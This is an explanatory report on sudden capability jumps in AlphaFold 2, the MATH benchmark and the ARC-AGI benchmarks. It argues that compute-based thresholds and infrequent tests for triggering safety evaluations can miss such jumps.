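Jumper and colleagues removed parts of AlphaFold 2 one at a time and concluded that many mechanisms contributed to its accuracy. Either of the network's two triangle updates was enough to produce accurate structures, though both together worked better. Training the network on its own predictions also helped considerably.

The evidence on recycling is less clear. Jumper and colleagues write that it "contributes markedly to accuracy". AlQuraishi, who reviewed their paper for the journal, interprets the results differently in *The AlphaFold2 Method Paper* (2021). In his reading, accuracy barely changed when the researchers removed either recycling or the special attention mechanism in the second part of the network, but dropped considerably when they removed both. Each can apparently compensate for much of the loss of the other, so removing one at a time makes both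 seem less important than they are.

The data show a similar pattern. AlphaFold 2 searched several databases for related sequences. Removing one large collection lowered its average score on the contest proteins by 0.4 points, removing another lowered it by 0.7, and removing both lowered it by 6.1. Accuracy was also substantially lower for proteins with fewer than about 30 related sequences, while having more than 100 added little.

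Extra computation at prediction time seems to have improved accuracy very little. In the contest, DeepMind ran the main part of the network several times for each prediction, with different random selections from the alignment. It later found that a version without this repetition was about as accurate and eight times faster. That version took roughly one minute on a single GPU for a protein of 384 amino acids.

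### What AlphaFold 2 left unsolved

AlphaFold 2 predicts one fixed shape for one chain. Many proteins work in complexes with others, switch between shapes or have flexible regions. Of the five targets on which AlphaFold 2 scored below 70, three were parts of complexes. AlphaFold 2 also does not show how a protein gets from an unfolded chain to its final shape, the question that gave the "protein folding problem" its name.

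AlQuraishi argued in 2020 that most of what remained, including complexes, had become engineering, which is hard work but has a known route. He has mostly been right about complexes. *Progress and Bottlenecks for Deep Learning in Computational Structure Biology* (Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues, 2025) describes a huge improvement at CASP15 in 2022 from methods based on AlphaFold. By CASP16 in 2024, the best predictions scored about 0.8 out of 1 for identifying where the chains touch, although complexes of antibodies with their targets remained difficult.

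*Accurate structure prediction of biomolecular interactions with AlphaFold 3* (Abramson, Adler and colleagues, 2024) presented a successor designed to predict interactions between molecules. At CASP16, AlphaFold 3 beat every entrant at predicting how small, drug-like molecules sit in a protein. Its median error was just over 1 Å, close to what a chemist designing a drug would want, but it failed badly on a substantial number of cases. No method was good at predicting how strongly the molecules bind.

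Single-protein prediction had little room left to improve. *CASP16 Protein Monomer Structure Prediction Assessment* (2025) found that the contest had produced the right overall fold for every target. Progress was much slower on proteins with several shapes and on RNA, a chain molecule related to DNA. When no similar RNA structure was available to copy from, nearly all predictions were poor, and deep learning did no better than older methods. Kryshtafovych and colleagues think the main reason is that researchers have measured far fewer RNA structures than protein structures. If so, AlphaFold 2's design needed decades of laboratory data to produce its jump in accuracy.

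### A jump at low training computation

Jumper and colleagues trained AlphaFold 2 on 128 cores of Google's TPU v3 chips, which are specialised for neural networks. The main stage took about a week and a final stage about four days. DeepMind compared the hardware to 100 to 200 GPUs. AlphaGo had used about as many, though older ones, just to play against Fan Hui. In total, the researchers used several times as much computing as a single run, because they trained five versions for the contest as well as the network that supplied the extra training data.

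AlQuraishi considered this a lot of computing power by academic standards. But DeepMind called it "relatively modest" next to most of the large leading models of the time, which included language models such as OpenAI's GPT-3. Careful design was part of the reason it needed no more. For example, the researchers trained mainly on fragments of 256 amino acids, yet the finished network could predict the structures of proteins with more than 2,000. AlQuraishi had expected to find that DeepMind had overcome difficulties with sheer computing power, but he concluded almost the opposite. He estimated that academic groups would have needed at least five or six years to achieve the same result.

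Some safety frameworks use a threshold on training computation to decide when to test a model. Such a threshold would therefore have flagged AlphaFold 2 only if it had also flagged most of the large models of 2020. Effective compute would in principle include the better design, but nobody could have known how much to add for it before seeing how well the program performed.

Regular tests of the ability itself would have done better, but not if they were as far apart as the CASP contests. Suppose high scores on hard targets were dangerous, and a regulator had set an alert threshold at a median of 70 and a red line at 85. At the pace of 2016 to 2018, scores would have taken about a year and a half to rise from one to the other. AlphaFold 1 was 11 points below the alert threshold in 2018, and at the next contest, two years later, AlphaFold 2 was two points above the red line.

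## The MATH benchmark: why extrapolation from model size failed in 2022

MATH is a benchmark of 12,500 problems from American high-school mathematics competitions. When its creators published it in March 2021, the best model they tested solved 6.9% of the problems. They calculated that reaching 40% just by building larger models would take about 10<sup>35</sup> parameters, the adjustable numbers in a network. OpenAI's GPT-3 had 1.75 × 10<sup>11</sup>. Less than sixteen months later, Google's Minerva solved 50.3% with 5.4 × 10<sup>11</sup>.

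The trend in model size held up fairly well, but it was a poor guide to when scores would rise because Google changed things other than model size.

### The problems and the first scores

In one of the easier MATH problems, a boy has a red marble, a green one, a blue one and three identical yellow ones, and the solver must work out how many different pairs he can choose. The answer is 7, because he can take two yellows or any of six pairs of different colours. The problems cover seven subjects, including basic algebra, geometry and number theory, at five levels of difficulty. Each has a single final answer, so a computer can mark the responses. The benchmark reserves 5,000 problems for testing.

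Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset*, also gave 20 of the problems to each of six university students, who had an hour and no calculator. A student who disliked mathematics got 40%, while a three-time gold medallist at the International Mathematical Olympiad got 90% and lost marks only through arithmetic errors. These scores are only a rough guide, because four of the six students were co-authors of the paper.

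Language models scored between 3.0% and 6.9% on MATH. GPT-3 was more than a hundred times the size of the largest GPT-2 but scored lower (5.2% against 6.9%), partly because the researchers couldn't give it the same extra training on mathematics. At least one person told the researchers that the dataset was pointless because it was so far beyond what models could do.

### Where 10<sup>35</sup> came from

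The estimate assumes that accuracy rises by a fixed amount each time the number of parameters *N* grows tenfold:

$$\text{accuracy} = a + b \log_{10} N$$

The smallest GPT-2 model, with 0.1 billion parameters, scored 5.4%, and the largest, with 1.5 billion, scored 6.9%. These two points are enough to reproduce the published figure:

1. Going from 0.1 to 1.5 billion is a factor of 15, or 1.18 tenfold increases. It added 1.5 percentage points, so *b* is about 1.28 points per tenfold increase.
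2. Getting from 6.9% to 40% requires another 33.1 points, which is about 26 tenfold increases.
3. Multiplying 1.5 billion by 10<sup>26</sup> gives roughly 10<sup>35</sup>.

The result is extremely sensitive to small errors. If the largest GPT-2 had answered about 50 more of the 5,000 test questions correctly, for a score of 7.9%, the same calculation would give about 10<sup>24</sup> parameters. A straight line is also a doubtful choice for scores this close to zero, where the curves that Epoch AI fits to benchmarks are nearly flat.

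Extrapolating from model size holds everything else fixed, including the training data, the training method and the way the model answers. Hendrycks and colleagues knew this. They made their estimate conditional on the trend continuing, and concluded that progress would need new algorithms.

Their own experiments already showed that data could matter more than size. After training on a large collection they had built from computer-generated problems and exercises from the teaching website Khan Academy, the smallest GPT-2 scored 5.4%. This was slightly better than a version of GPT-3 with 130 times as many parameters that had trained only on MATH's own problems.

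Another experiment was also misleading. When the largest GPT-2 wrote out a full solution before giving its answer, its score fell from 6.9% to 5.3%. The researchers suspected that an early mistake caused errors in the rest of the solution. They expected written solutions to help once models wrote them more reliably, but anyone looking only at the scores would have dropped the idea. Early end-to-end programs for predicting protein structure had looked similarly unpromising.

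### What forecasters expected

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a co-author of the MATH paper, commissioned forecasts of the best published scores on MATH and three other benchmarks as of 30 June each year from 2022 to 2025. He recruited the forecasters through Hypermind, a platform that pays people for accurate predictions. They chose to take part and were mostly generalists, not AI researchers. Their median forecast for MATH was 12.7% for 2022, 21% for 2023, 31% for 2024 and 52% for 2025.

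The forecasters expected far too little progress on MATH, even though Steinhardt had been surprised by how much they predicted. Steinhardt (2022) reports in *AI forecasting one year in* that the 2022 result was well outside their 90% interval. Minerva's score of 50.3% was close to what they had expected for 2025, so it came almost three years earlier than they had forecast.

The forecasters may not have been trying very hard, since the prize money was about $80 per person for each benchmark. The website also limited how wide a forecast could be. But Steinhardt had separately paid about $2,500 to Samotsvety, a forecasting group with a good track record, to forecast MATH in 2026 with no such limit. It thought there was about a three in four chance that the best score would still be below 50.3% that year.

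Eli Lifland, who took part in the Hypermind contest, thinks a better website would not have corrected his own forecast. In *Personal forecasting retrospective* (Lifland, 2022), he attributes his error to underestimating how many easy improvements were still available and how quickly scores tend to rise on new language benchmarks. Owain Evans, an AI researcher, similarly argued in a comment on Steinhardt's post that hardly anyone had tried MATH yet, so the low scores were weak evidence that it was hard. On LAMBADA, an earlier language benchmark, the best score had risen from 7.3% to 49% within a year. The argument resembles Christiano's explanation for the jump in Go.

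Google announced Minerva on 30 June 2022, the day the forecast came due. A day earlier, the best published score was still 6.9%, and the forecasters would have seemed too optimistic. Published scores also understated what existing models could do. OpenAI's davinci-002, which was already publicly available, scored 19.1% when the Minerva team tested it.

### What Google changed

Minerva started from PaLM, a general language model that Google announced in April 2022. *Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models* (Lewkowycz, Andreassen and colleagues, 2022) describes three main ingredients.

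The first was further training on mathematical text. The Minerva team collected 38.5 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) from scientific papers and from web pages containing formulas. Programs that clean web pages for training had often removed formulas, but the team took care to keep them.

The second was written-out reasoning, or *chain of thought*. The researchers put four problems with worked solutions before each question, and the model likewise wrote out its steps before its answer. Writing out steps first had made GPT-2 worse.

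The third was a majority vote. The model solved each problem many times with some randomness, 64 times for the largest version and 256 for the smaller ones, and its most common final answer was the one that counted. Suppose a model gets a problem right in 30 of 100 attempts, and no single wrong answer comes up more than 10 times. One attempt has a 30% chance of being right, but the vote picks the right answer. The vote would fail if the same misunderstanding led to one wrong answer 40 times.

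### Splitting the gain

Lewkowycz and colleagues tested PaLM and Minerva at the same three sizes, so readers can separate the effects of the changes from the effect of size.

| Parameters | PaLM | Minerva, one answer | Minerva, majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 1.5% | 14.1% | 25.4% |
| 62 billion | 4.4% | 27.6% | 43.4% |
| 540 billion | 8.8% | 33.6% | 50.3% |

At the largest size, the score rose by 41.5 points, from 8.8 to 50.3. Training on mathematical text raised it to 33.6, a gain of 24.8 points, or about 60% of the total. The vote added the other 16.7 points, or about 40%. The split could differ if the vote were counted first, but the researchers didn't report PaLM's score with a vote and without the extra training.

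The effect of written-out reasoning is harder to isolate, because PaLM also received the worked examples. They weren't enough on their own, since PaLM scored only 8.8%. Steinhardt (2022), in *Forecasting ML benchmarks in 2023*, cites gains from them on other tasks, of about 40 points for PaLM on a set of easier word problems and of 5 to 25 points elsewhere. On MATH, the reasoning probably helped mainly in combination with the other changes. A model that has seen more mathematics makes fewer mistakes in its steps, and voting works best when attempts can take different routes.

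Training a model on MATH's own practice problems helped much less. When the researchers did this with the smallest PaLM, its score rose from 1.5% to at most 5.6%. The smallest Minerva, which had not been trained on those problems, scored 14.1%.

### Was Minerva just a very large model?

Size alone does not explain Minerva's result. Its largest version had 360 times as many parameters as the largest GPT-2, but PaLM was just as large and scored only 8.8%. That is close to the score of about 10% predicted by extending the GPT-2 line to 540 billion parameters, though the comparison is loose because GPT-2 had trained on mathematics exercises and PaLM had not.

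The smaller versions of Minerva are better evidence. The 62-billion-parameter version had about a third as many parameters as GPT-3, yet with a majority vote it scored 43.4%, above the 40% that was supposed to require 10<sup>35</sup> parameters. Even the 8-billion version scored almost three times as high as the largest PaLM.

Size still mattered, and it mattered more after the method changed. As with AlphaGo's GPUs, the gains from method and size can't simply be added together. Going from 8 to 62 billion parameters added 2.9 points for PaLM and 18 points for Minerva with majority voting. Going from 62 to 540 billion added only about 7 points for Minerva, but that probably understates the benefit of size, because the 540-billion model's additional training used less than a quarter as much text as the 62-billion model's.

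The changes also required little extra training computation. By Steinhardt's estimate, the new mathematical data was about 5% as large as PaLM's original training data, and the largest Minerva model was trained on only about two thirds of it. The further training therefore added roughly 3% to the computation used to train PaLM, and the vote required no training. A company that retested its models only after a sixfold increase in raw training computation would not have retested Minerva.

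### Had the model memorised the answers?

Many competition problems are on the web along with their solutions, so a model may have seen the answers during training, which researchers call *contamination*. Lewkowycz and colleagues ran three checks on the 62-billion version and found little sign of it:

- They took the 100 problems on which the model's correct answers had the most votes and searched the web pages in the training data for similar text. They read the 250 closest passages, and none contained any of the problems.
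- They rewrote 20 problems that the model had solved, changing the wording or the numbers. The model did not do clearly better on the originals.
- They compared the model's solutions with the official ones. For 160 of the 5,000 test problems, at least one correct attempt closely resembled the official solution, but these were mostly short. Discarding the attempts that resembled official solutions hardly changed the score.

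The first two checks used small samples, and the search did not cover the scientific papers. Still, a model that relied on memory should have done worse when the numbers changed. The checks also don't cover later models, which trained on newer copies of the web that were more likely to contain the benchmark because it had become popular.

A model can also reach a correct answer through bad reasoning. The researchers read the solutions to 100 random problems and estimated that about 8% of the model's correct answers came from solutions with wrong or incomplete steps, and 30% at the hardest level. Excluding those answers would lower the 62-billion-parameter version's single-answer score of 27.6% by only about two points.

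### From 50% to saturation

After Minerva, Steinhardt and his students forecast the June 2023 score themselves. They listed improvements that nobody had yet made, such as a better way than voting to choose among answers, and guessed how much each would add. They also looked at how progress on other benchmarks had slowed after a big jump. Steinhardt's median forecast was 73%. Extending the rate of progress since March 2021 would have given 85%.

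The result was 69.6%, from a version of GPT-4 that OpenAI had trained further on mathematics. *AI forecasting two years in* (Steinhardt, 2023) attributes about 11 points of the 19-point gain to a larger and better-trained base model and about 8 to training the model on its own correct step-by-step solutions. The forecast did well partly because the jump had already happened and the next improvements were easier to see. Forecasters have since been close on some other mathematics benchmarks too. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports that their median forecast for FrontierMath at the end of 2025 was 40% and the result was 40.7%.

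In August 2023 GPT-4 reached 84.3% on MATH using a tool that runs code. That score isn't really comparable with the earlier ones, because a short program can solve many competition problems by trying a thousand possible answers. A commenter on Steinhardt's post who had helped collect the human scores raised this objection.

By 2025, reasoning models, which developers train by reinforcement learning, scored 97.3% on MATH-500, a set of 500 of the benchmark's test problems. The Hypermind forecasters had originally expected 52% for that year. In July 2026, several AI systems got full marks at the International Mathematical Olympiad, according to *Hurtling through 2026*.

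## ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2: puzzles that larger language models did not solve

ARC-AGI-1 is a benchmark of coloured-grid puzzles that most people find easy. OpenAI's GPT-3 solved none in 2020. By 2024 developers had scaled up language models more than 10,000-fold, but GPT-4o solved only 5%. In December 2024 a preview version of OpenAI's o3 solved 75.7%, or 87.5% with about 172 times as much computation.

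The MATH paper at least calculated a model size that would reach 40%. François Chollet, the computer scientist who designed ARC-AGI, thought that making the same kind of model larger would not enable it to learn new skills. AI systems solved his puzzles even though he was mostly right about this.

### A new rule for every puzzle

Each puzzle usually shows about three pairs of grids. In every pair, the same rule turns the first grid into the second. The solver has to work out the rule and gets two attempts at applying it to a new grid. Grids have at most 30 by 30 cells, in up to ten colours.

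*PotARCin* (Beger, Yi and Mitchell, 2026) discusses a simple example. All the grids are three cells by three. Each row of the input grid contains one grey cell, and the position of that cell determines the colour of the whole corresponding row in the output grid. Suppose the demonstrations show that a grey cell on the left gives a red row, one in the middle a yellow row and one on the right a green row. If the grey cells in a new input grid are on the right, the left and the right, the output rows are green, red and green.

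François Chollet's *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) defined intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills, rather than how skilled it already is. With enough training data, a developer can get a system to almost any level of skill at a fixed task, so a high score may be weak evidence of the ability to learn. Chollet therefore gave each ARC puzzle its own rule, so that nobody could practise for it. The puzzles need no language or specialised knowledge, only ideas that children pick up very early, such as objects, counting and basic geometry.

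*ARC Prize 2024* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2024) explains that an ordinary neural network relates a new situation to ones it saw in training and does not adapt while answering. The prediction for language models was therefore that more data and parameters would let them recall more rules but wouldn't help them construct a rule they had never seen.

### The flat years

For several years the scores fitted this prediction well. In the first competition, in 2020, no neural network scored above 1%. The winner reached 20% with a brute-force program search, which tried combinations of simple operations until one reproduced all the demonstrations. Four years later the record had risen only to about 33%. Chollet and his colleagues concluded that progress towards general intelligence had stalled.

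In June 2024 ARC Prize, which Chollet founded with Mike Knoop, offered $600,000 for an open-source program that could solve 85% of its private puzzles. Nobody claimed the money that year. The 2024 report, which describes the benchmark as of 5 December, called this "strong evidence that the solution does not yet exist". OpenAI announced o3 on 20 December.

The record scores made the puzzles look harder for computers than they were. The 2020 entrants had together solved 49% of the private puzzles, nearly all by brute force. Cheap programs that nobody would call intelligent could therefore solve about half the benchmark, while the most expensive language models in the world solved almost none of it.

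### Program sampling and test-time training

Two methods were already making progress on the puzzles in 2024. In June, Ryan Greenblatt's *Getting 50% (SoTA) on ARC-AGI with GPT-4o* described having GPT-4o write about 8,000 short programs for each puzzle. About 3,000 of these were attempts to fix earlier programs that had nearly worked. Greenblatt ran every program on the puzzle's demonstrations and took the most common answer among the programs that reproduced all of them.

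Greenblatt spent six days on this and solved 50% of a sample of 100 public puzzles. ARC Prize then confirmed a score of 43% on its *semi-private* set, 100 unpublished puzzles that it uses to test commercial models. That run used about 2,000 programs per puzzle. GPT-4o had solved 5% of the same set when asked directly.

Each doubling of the number of programs added about three percentage points. In September, ARC Prize noticed the same kind of relation in OpenAI's results for o1-preview, OpenAI's first reasoning model, which scored 18%. In *OpenAI o1 Results on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024), ARC Prize nevertheless argued that beating the benchmark through search would take more than 100 million programs per puzzle, and that "practicality alone rules out" such a search. The estimate assumed that the model writing the programs would not improve, much as the MATH estimate had assumed that the method would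 not change.

The other method was *test-time training*, which adjusts a model's parameters separately for each puzzle. Three demonstrations are too few to train on, so entrants made more, for example by rotating the grids or swapping colours. They briefly trained the model on these variants before having it predict the answer. Using this method, a team called the ARChitects won the 2024 competition with 53.5%, and another, MindsAI, scored 55.5% but kept its program secret. Each team's program had 12 hours on one ageing GPU to attempt all 100 private puzzles. Language models that predicted the grid directly without such training never scored above 11%.

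*The Surprising Effectiveness of Test-Time Training for Few-Shot Learning* (2024), whose version of test-time training scored 47.5%, traces the idea to work from 1992, and MindsAI had been using it on these puzzles since 2023. Someone who followed only the scores of commercial models would have seen 18% as late as the autumn of 2024, and would have missed the competition record passing 50% before o3 appeared.

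### What o3-preview did

ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) reports that o3-preview scored 75.7% when it made six attempts at each puzzle and 87.5% when it made 1,024. In both cases, a single attempt averaged about 56,000 tokens, roughly the length of a short novel.

OpenAI has revealed little about how o3 works. It used reinforcement learning to improve o3's step-by-step reasoning, as with other reasoning models. ARC Prize supposes that the reward came partly from automatic checks in subjects such as mathematics and programming. In *Did OpenAI Just Solve Abstract Reasoning?* (2024), Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute who co-wrote *PotARCin*, says she understands o3's last step to be a majority vote among its attempts. Google's Minerva had used the same kind of vote on MATH.

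Researchers disagreed about what o3 did within an attempt. Chollet guessed that it searched through possible lines of reasoning, perhaps with a second model to judge them, much as AlphaGo searched through moves. Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI thought this guess was misguided and that o3 could be a single language model generating one token after another. Mitchell did not know who was right.

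The large number of attempts explains only a small part of the jump. Increasing attempts from six to 1,024, which is between seven and eight doublings, added 11.8 points, or about 1.6 per doubling. With six attempts, o3-preview already scored more than four times as high as o1-preview.

Part of the difference could come from OpenAI having trained o3-preview on 75% of the 400 public training puzzles. The rules allowed this, since ARC Prize publishes those puzzles for training, but it makes the comparison with earlier models less clear. ARC Prize could not test a version without this training, so nobody outside OpenAI knows how much it helped.

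The cost is also uncertain, because OpenAI never sold o3-preview. ARC Prize now estimates, from the price of a later model, that it cost $26 per puzzle on the smaller budget and $4,560 on the larger. *ARC-AGI-2* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2025) instead gives estimates of $200 and $20,000. ARC Prize had paid people about $5 per puzzle.

### The o3 that OpenAI released

The version of o3 that OpenAI released in April 2025 was a different model from the earlier one. It used less computation per answer, was adapted for chat, and had no direct training on ARC puzzles. ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) reports that it scored 41% on its low reasoning setting and 53% on medium. On high, it returned answers for only 37 of the 100 puzzles, too few for a fair score.

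Epoch AI's curve for ARC-AGI gives a rough estimate of how far ahead of the trend each version of o3 was. On that curve, rising from o1-preview's 18% to the released o3's 53% takes about 8 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, or between six and seven months at 14 points a year. The released o3 came seven months after o1-preview, so it was roughly on trend. Rising to o3-preview's 75.7% takes about 12 points, or nearly eleven months, but o3-preview came just over three months after o1-preview. With the larger budget, o3-preview was almost eleven months ahead of the trend.

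But the pace of 14 points a year is known only in hindsight. Even the released version of o3 was about eight months ahead of the trend from before reasoning models, which was 6 points a year.

### ARC-AGI-2

ARC Prize had been working on harder puzzles for years when it published ARC-AGI-2 in March 2025, partly because brute force worked too well on ARC-AGI-1. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI*, a 2026 survey, points out that most ARC-AGI-1 puzzles take only one or two steps of reasoning, so a search for the right program does not have to go deep.

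ARC-AGI-2 puzzles have the same format as those in ARC-AGI-1 but combine several rules. In one, the solver must cut out a framed area, resize the coloured shapes around it and fit each into a hole of the same shape. In others, each step depends on the result of the previous one. People take about 300 seconds on average, compared with 30 seconds for an ARC-AGI-1 puzzle, according to *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). Chollet and his colleagues tested candidate puzzles on 407 members of the public and kept only those that at least two people had solved.

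In December 2024 ARC Prize said that o3 might score below 30% on ARC-AGI-2 even with a large budget. In May 2025 the released version of o3 scored 3.0%, and Chollet and colleagues regard anything under 5% as noise. The ARChitects' program, which had solved 56% of the semi-private ARC-AGI-1 puzzles, scored 2.5% on ARC-AGI-2.

| Date | System | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | GPT-3 | 0% | – |
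| 2024 | GPT-4o | 5% | – |
| September 2024 | o1-preview | 18% | – |
| December 2024 | o3-preview | 75.7% and 87.5% | – |
| April 2025 | o3, medium setting | 53% | 3.0% |
| December 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | – | 37.6% |
| December 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro with Poetiq's harness | – | 54% |
| March 2026 | GPT-5.4 Pro | – | 83.3% |
| November 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | 98.5% | 95.8% |

By December 2025, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had reached 37.6% at $2.20 per puzzle (ARC Prize, 2025). The company Poetiq scored higher with a *refinement loop*, software that has a model propose a solution, checks it and sends the result back for another try. The loop raised the score of Google's Gemini 3 Pro from 31% to 54% without any retraining, though the cost per puzzle rose from $0.81 to $31.

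OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro scored 83.3% on ARC-AGI-2 in March 2026, according to the company IntuitionLabs, and ARC Prize's *Results* lists GPT-6.2 Astra at 95.8% in November. Small teams also caught up in the annual competition. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the best entry in December 2026, an open-source program that runs offline, scored 91.25%, up from 24% for the 2025 winner. ARC-AGI-2 went unsolved for about one year, compared with five years for ARC-AGI-1.

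### What a high score shows

A model that solves most of ARC-AGI-1 and almost none of ARC-AGI-2 has probably learned something narrower than the ability to pick up any new rule. Mitchell raised this possibility the day after OpenAI announced o3. She had liked the benchmark because a solver was supposed to learn each puzzle from a few demonstrations, without practice on similar puzzles or much computation. Each of the best systems of 2024 violated at least one of these assumptions.

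Mitchell also recalled a network that learned to play the video game Breakout extremely well. When researchers moved the paddle up by a few pixels, the network played much worse, so it had apparently never learned what a paddle was. She wanted to know whether o3's rules would still work after similar changes.

*PotARCin* is a test of this kind, on five models from early 2026. Beger and colleagues took 400 ARC-AGI-1 training puzzles and checked whether a model could use each rule in five other ways:

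- write a program that carries out the rule;
- judge which of five new pairs of grids follow it;
- invent a new example;
- repair a pair that breaks the rule;
- work backwards from a second grid to a possible first one.

The models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic solved 84–89% of the puzzles in the usual way. The share of puzzles on which a model also passed every extra test was only 21–58% across all five models, and 1–8% on 50 new puzzles that the researchers wrote.

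These numbers make the models look somewhat worse than they are. A model that passed each test 85% of the time, independently of the others, would pass all five only 44% of the time. The researchers mostly used low reasoning settings, and they didn't give people the same five tests, so there is no human score to compare with. But the models also made mistakes on puzzles for which they had written a correct program, so not knowing the rule can't be the whole explanation.

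Familiarity with the puzzles may also raise scores. While checking Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, ARC Prize sent it grids of numbers without mentioning ARC or colours. In its reasoning, the model called 3 green and 6 magenta, matching ARC's colour code. Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026) conclude in *ARC Prize 2025* that the secret puzzles are similar enough to the public ones for a model to benefit from the public ones without having seen any answers. They cannot tell how large the effect is.

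Chollet says a high score on ARC-AGI was never meant to prove general intelligence. He called the benchmark a research tool, and said that general intelligence will have arrived when nobody can make puzzles that are easy for people and hard for AI. On this view, it is normal for a model to fail the next version, and the important question is how long models keep failing it. Marcus (2026), in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, also calls success on ARC-AGI impressive but not proof of general intelligence, and thinks the key question is how robust the ability is.

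The strongest models of late 2026 have also nearly solved ARC-AGI-3, which consists of interactive games. But high scores on the first two versions do not guarantee a high score on the third. Inkling 2 Small, from the company Thinking Machines, scored 96.5% on ARC-AGI-1, 81.7% on ARC-AGI-2 and 2.55% on ARC-AGI-3.

For a red line, whether a model can do the harmful task matters more than whether it understands the underlying rule. A cyberattack still works even if the model needed a thousand attempts to find it, as long as the model can check which attempt succeeded. Mitchell's doubts matter more when a company uses an easy test as a stand-in for a dangerous ability. Greenblatt warned that effort on ARC puzzles could raise scores greatly without helping on realistic tasks, and he preferred to test models directly on the work of researchers and engineers.

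### New ideas or more computation?

When ARC Prize announced o3-preview's score, Chollet wrote that it "proves that architecture is everything" and that nobody could have reached it by running GPT-4 with more computation. Six months earlier, Greenblatt had predicted the opposite, that ARC-AGI would be one of many benchmarks that simply get "solved by scale".

Chollet has good evidence for his claim about training, including the years of flat scores and the results of some very small networks. In 2025 Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau built a network with 7 million parameters that revises its answer in up to 16 rounds. It solved 45% of ARC-AGI-1 and 8% of ARC-AGI-2. GPT-3, which has 25,000 times as many parameters, scored 0% on ARC-AGI-1.

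His claim is weaker for computation spent while answering. Greenblatt used more of it with a model from the GPT-4 family, and the score rose from 5% to 43%. This also required a good procedure. Greenblatt estimates that, without the step that repairs faulty programs, he would have needed about 100,000 programs per puzzle to reach 50%, instead of 8,000, and 1.5 million if he had also used his earliest prompts.

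The two views are therefore easier to reconcile than they sound. More training with the old methods helped very little. The new methods gave developers a way to turn computation into correct answers, and after that more computation helped. AlphaGo's neural networks had likewise given developers a way to turn GPU computation into stronger play. It is less clear what made o3-preview so much better than o1-preview, which already reasoned step by step. OpenAI may have had another new idea or put far more computation into the same one.

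In December 2025, ARC Prize judged that the main obstacle to a high score on ARC-AGI-2 was now engineering rather than a lack of new ideas, though new ideas were still needed to make solutions cheap. The best score then rose from 54% to 95.8% in under a year. AI companies publish too little about their models to show how much of that increase came from larger training runs.

Greenblatt and Poetiq both made large gains with already released models, without changing their parameters. A rule that triggers new tests only after much more training would have missed both gains, as it would have missed Minerva. Greenblatt concluded that benchmarks should allow generous computing budgets. If an AI system can do a task today at ten times the cost of human labour, it will probably do it far more cheaply within a few years, and a test with a tight budget would give no warning of this.

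## ARC-AGI-3: from under 1% to 99.9% in under six months

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of 135 small video games that come without instructions. When ARC Prize launched it on 25 March 2026, the best language model scored 0.5%. On 2 September OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the harness that ARC Prize uses for every company's models, and 99.9% with one that uses OpenAI's own memory features.

Much of that jump came from a better model. But in July OpenAI had nearly tripled an existing model's score by changing two settings, and outsiders had raised the same model's score to 95% on the public games.

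### Games without instructions

On each turn the player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours, and presses one of up to five keys, undoes the last move or clicks on a cell. The player also has to work out what the keys do and what counts as winning. In the game cd82, for example, the player has to turn a container and dip it in paint to reproduce a pattern shown in the corner.

Each game has several levels, and later levels build on earlier ones. According to *ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize gave each game to ten members of the public and kept only games that at least two of them finished. The median attempt took 7.4 minutes. Of the 135 games, 25 are public, 55 are semi-private (for testing commercial models) and 55 are fully private (for the annual competition). ARC Prize made the private games harder than the public ones and deliberately different from them, so scores on the two aren't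 comparable.

The score depends on how many actions the AI needs:

$$\text{level score} = \left(\frac{\text{actions a person needed}}{\text{actions the AI needed}}\right)^2$$

The human figure is roughly the median among testers who finished the level. If a person needed 10 actions and the AI needed 20, the AI gets 25%. If the AI needed 100, it would get 1%, but ARC Prize stops a model at five times the human median. Later levels count for more, so in a game with five levels, an AI that finishes only the first gets at most 6.7%.

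A score of 100% therefore means matching a typical successful tester on every level of every game, which few people would manage. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average tester scored 48% on the public games.

This rule makes progress look more sudden than it is. A model that finished every level with three times as many actions as a person would score 11%. Halving its actions would raise its score to 44%. A model that worked out the controls perfectly but not the goal would usually score 0%.

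### The scores from March to November

ARC Prize now reports results for two harnesses. With the *standard harness*, every model gets the same simple interface and can carry forward only the notes it writes. The *provider adapter* also keeps the model's private reasoning between moves and summarises long conversations, using features the model's developer offers customers. All scores below are for the semi-private games.

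| 2026 | Model | Harness | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | Standard | 0.50% |
| May | GPT-5.5 | Standard | 0.43% |
| May | Claude Opus 4.7 | Standard | 0.18% |
| June | Claude Opus 4.8 | Standard | 1.5% |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | Standard | 7.8% |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | Standard | 30.2% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | Standard | 62.7% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | Provider adapter | 99.9% |
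| November | Claude Fable 5.2 | Standard | 81.2% |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | Standard | 70.3% |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | Provider adapter | 100% |

The November figures are from Faisal, and the others are from ARC Prize. On the standard harness, the best score rose by about 7 points in the first three and a half months and by 55 in the next eight weeks. Opus 5 came midway through those eight weeks, and ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) notes that the model finished five public games no earlier model had beaten.

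Even the standard harness changed a little. Around the time of the Opus 4.8 test, ARC Prize reworded its prompt to explicitly invite models to pass notes to their next turn (*Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3*). Nobody has published how much this helped.

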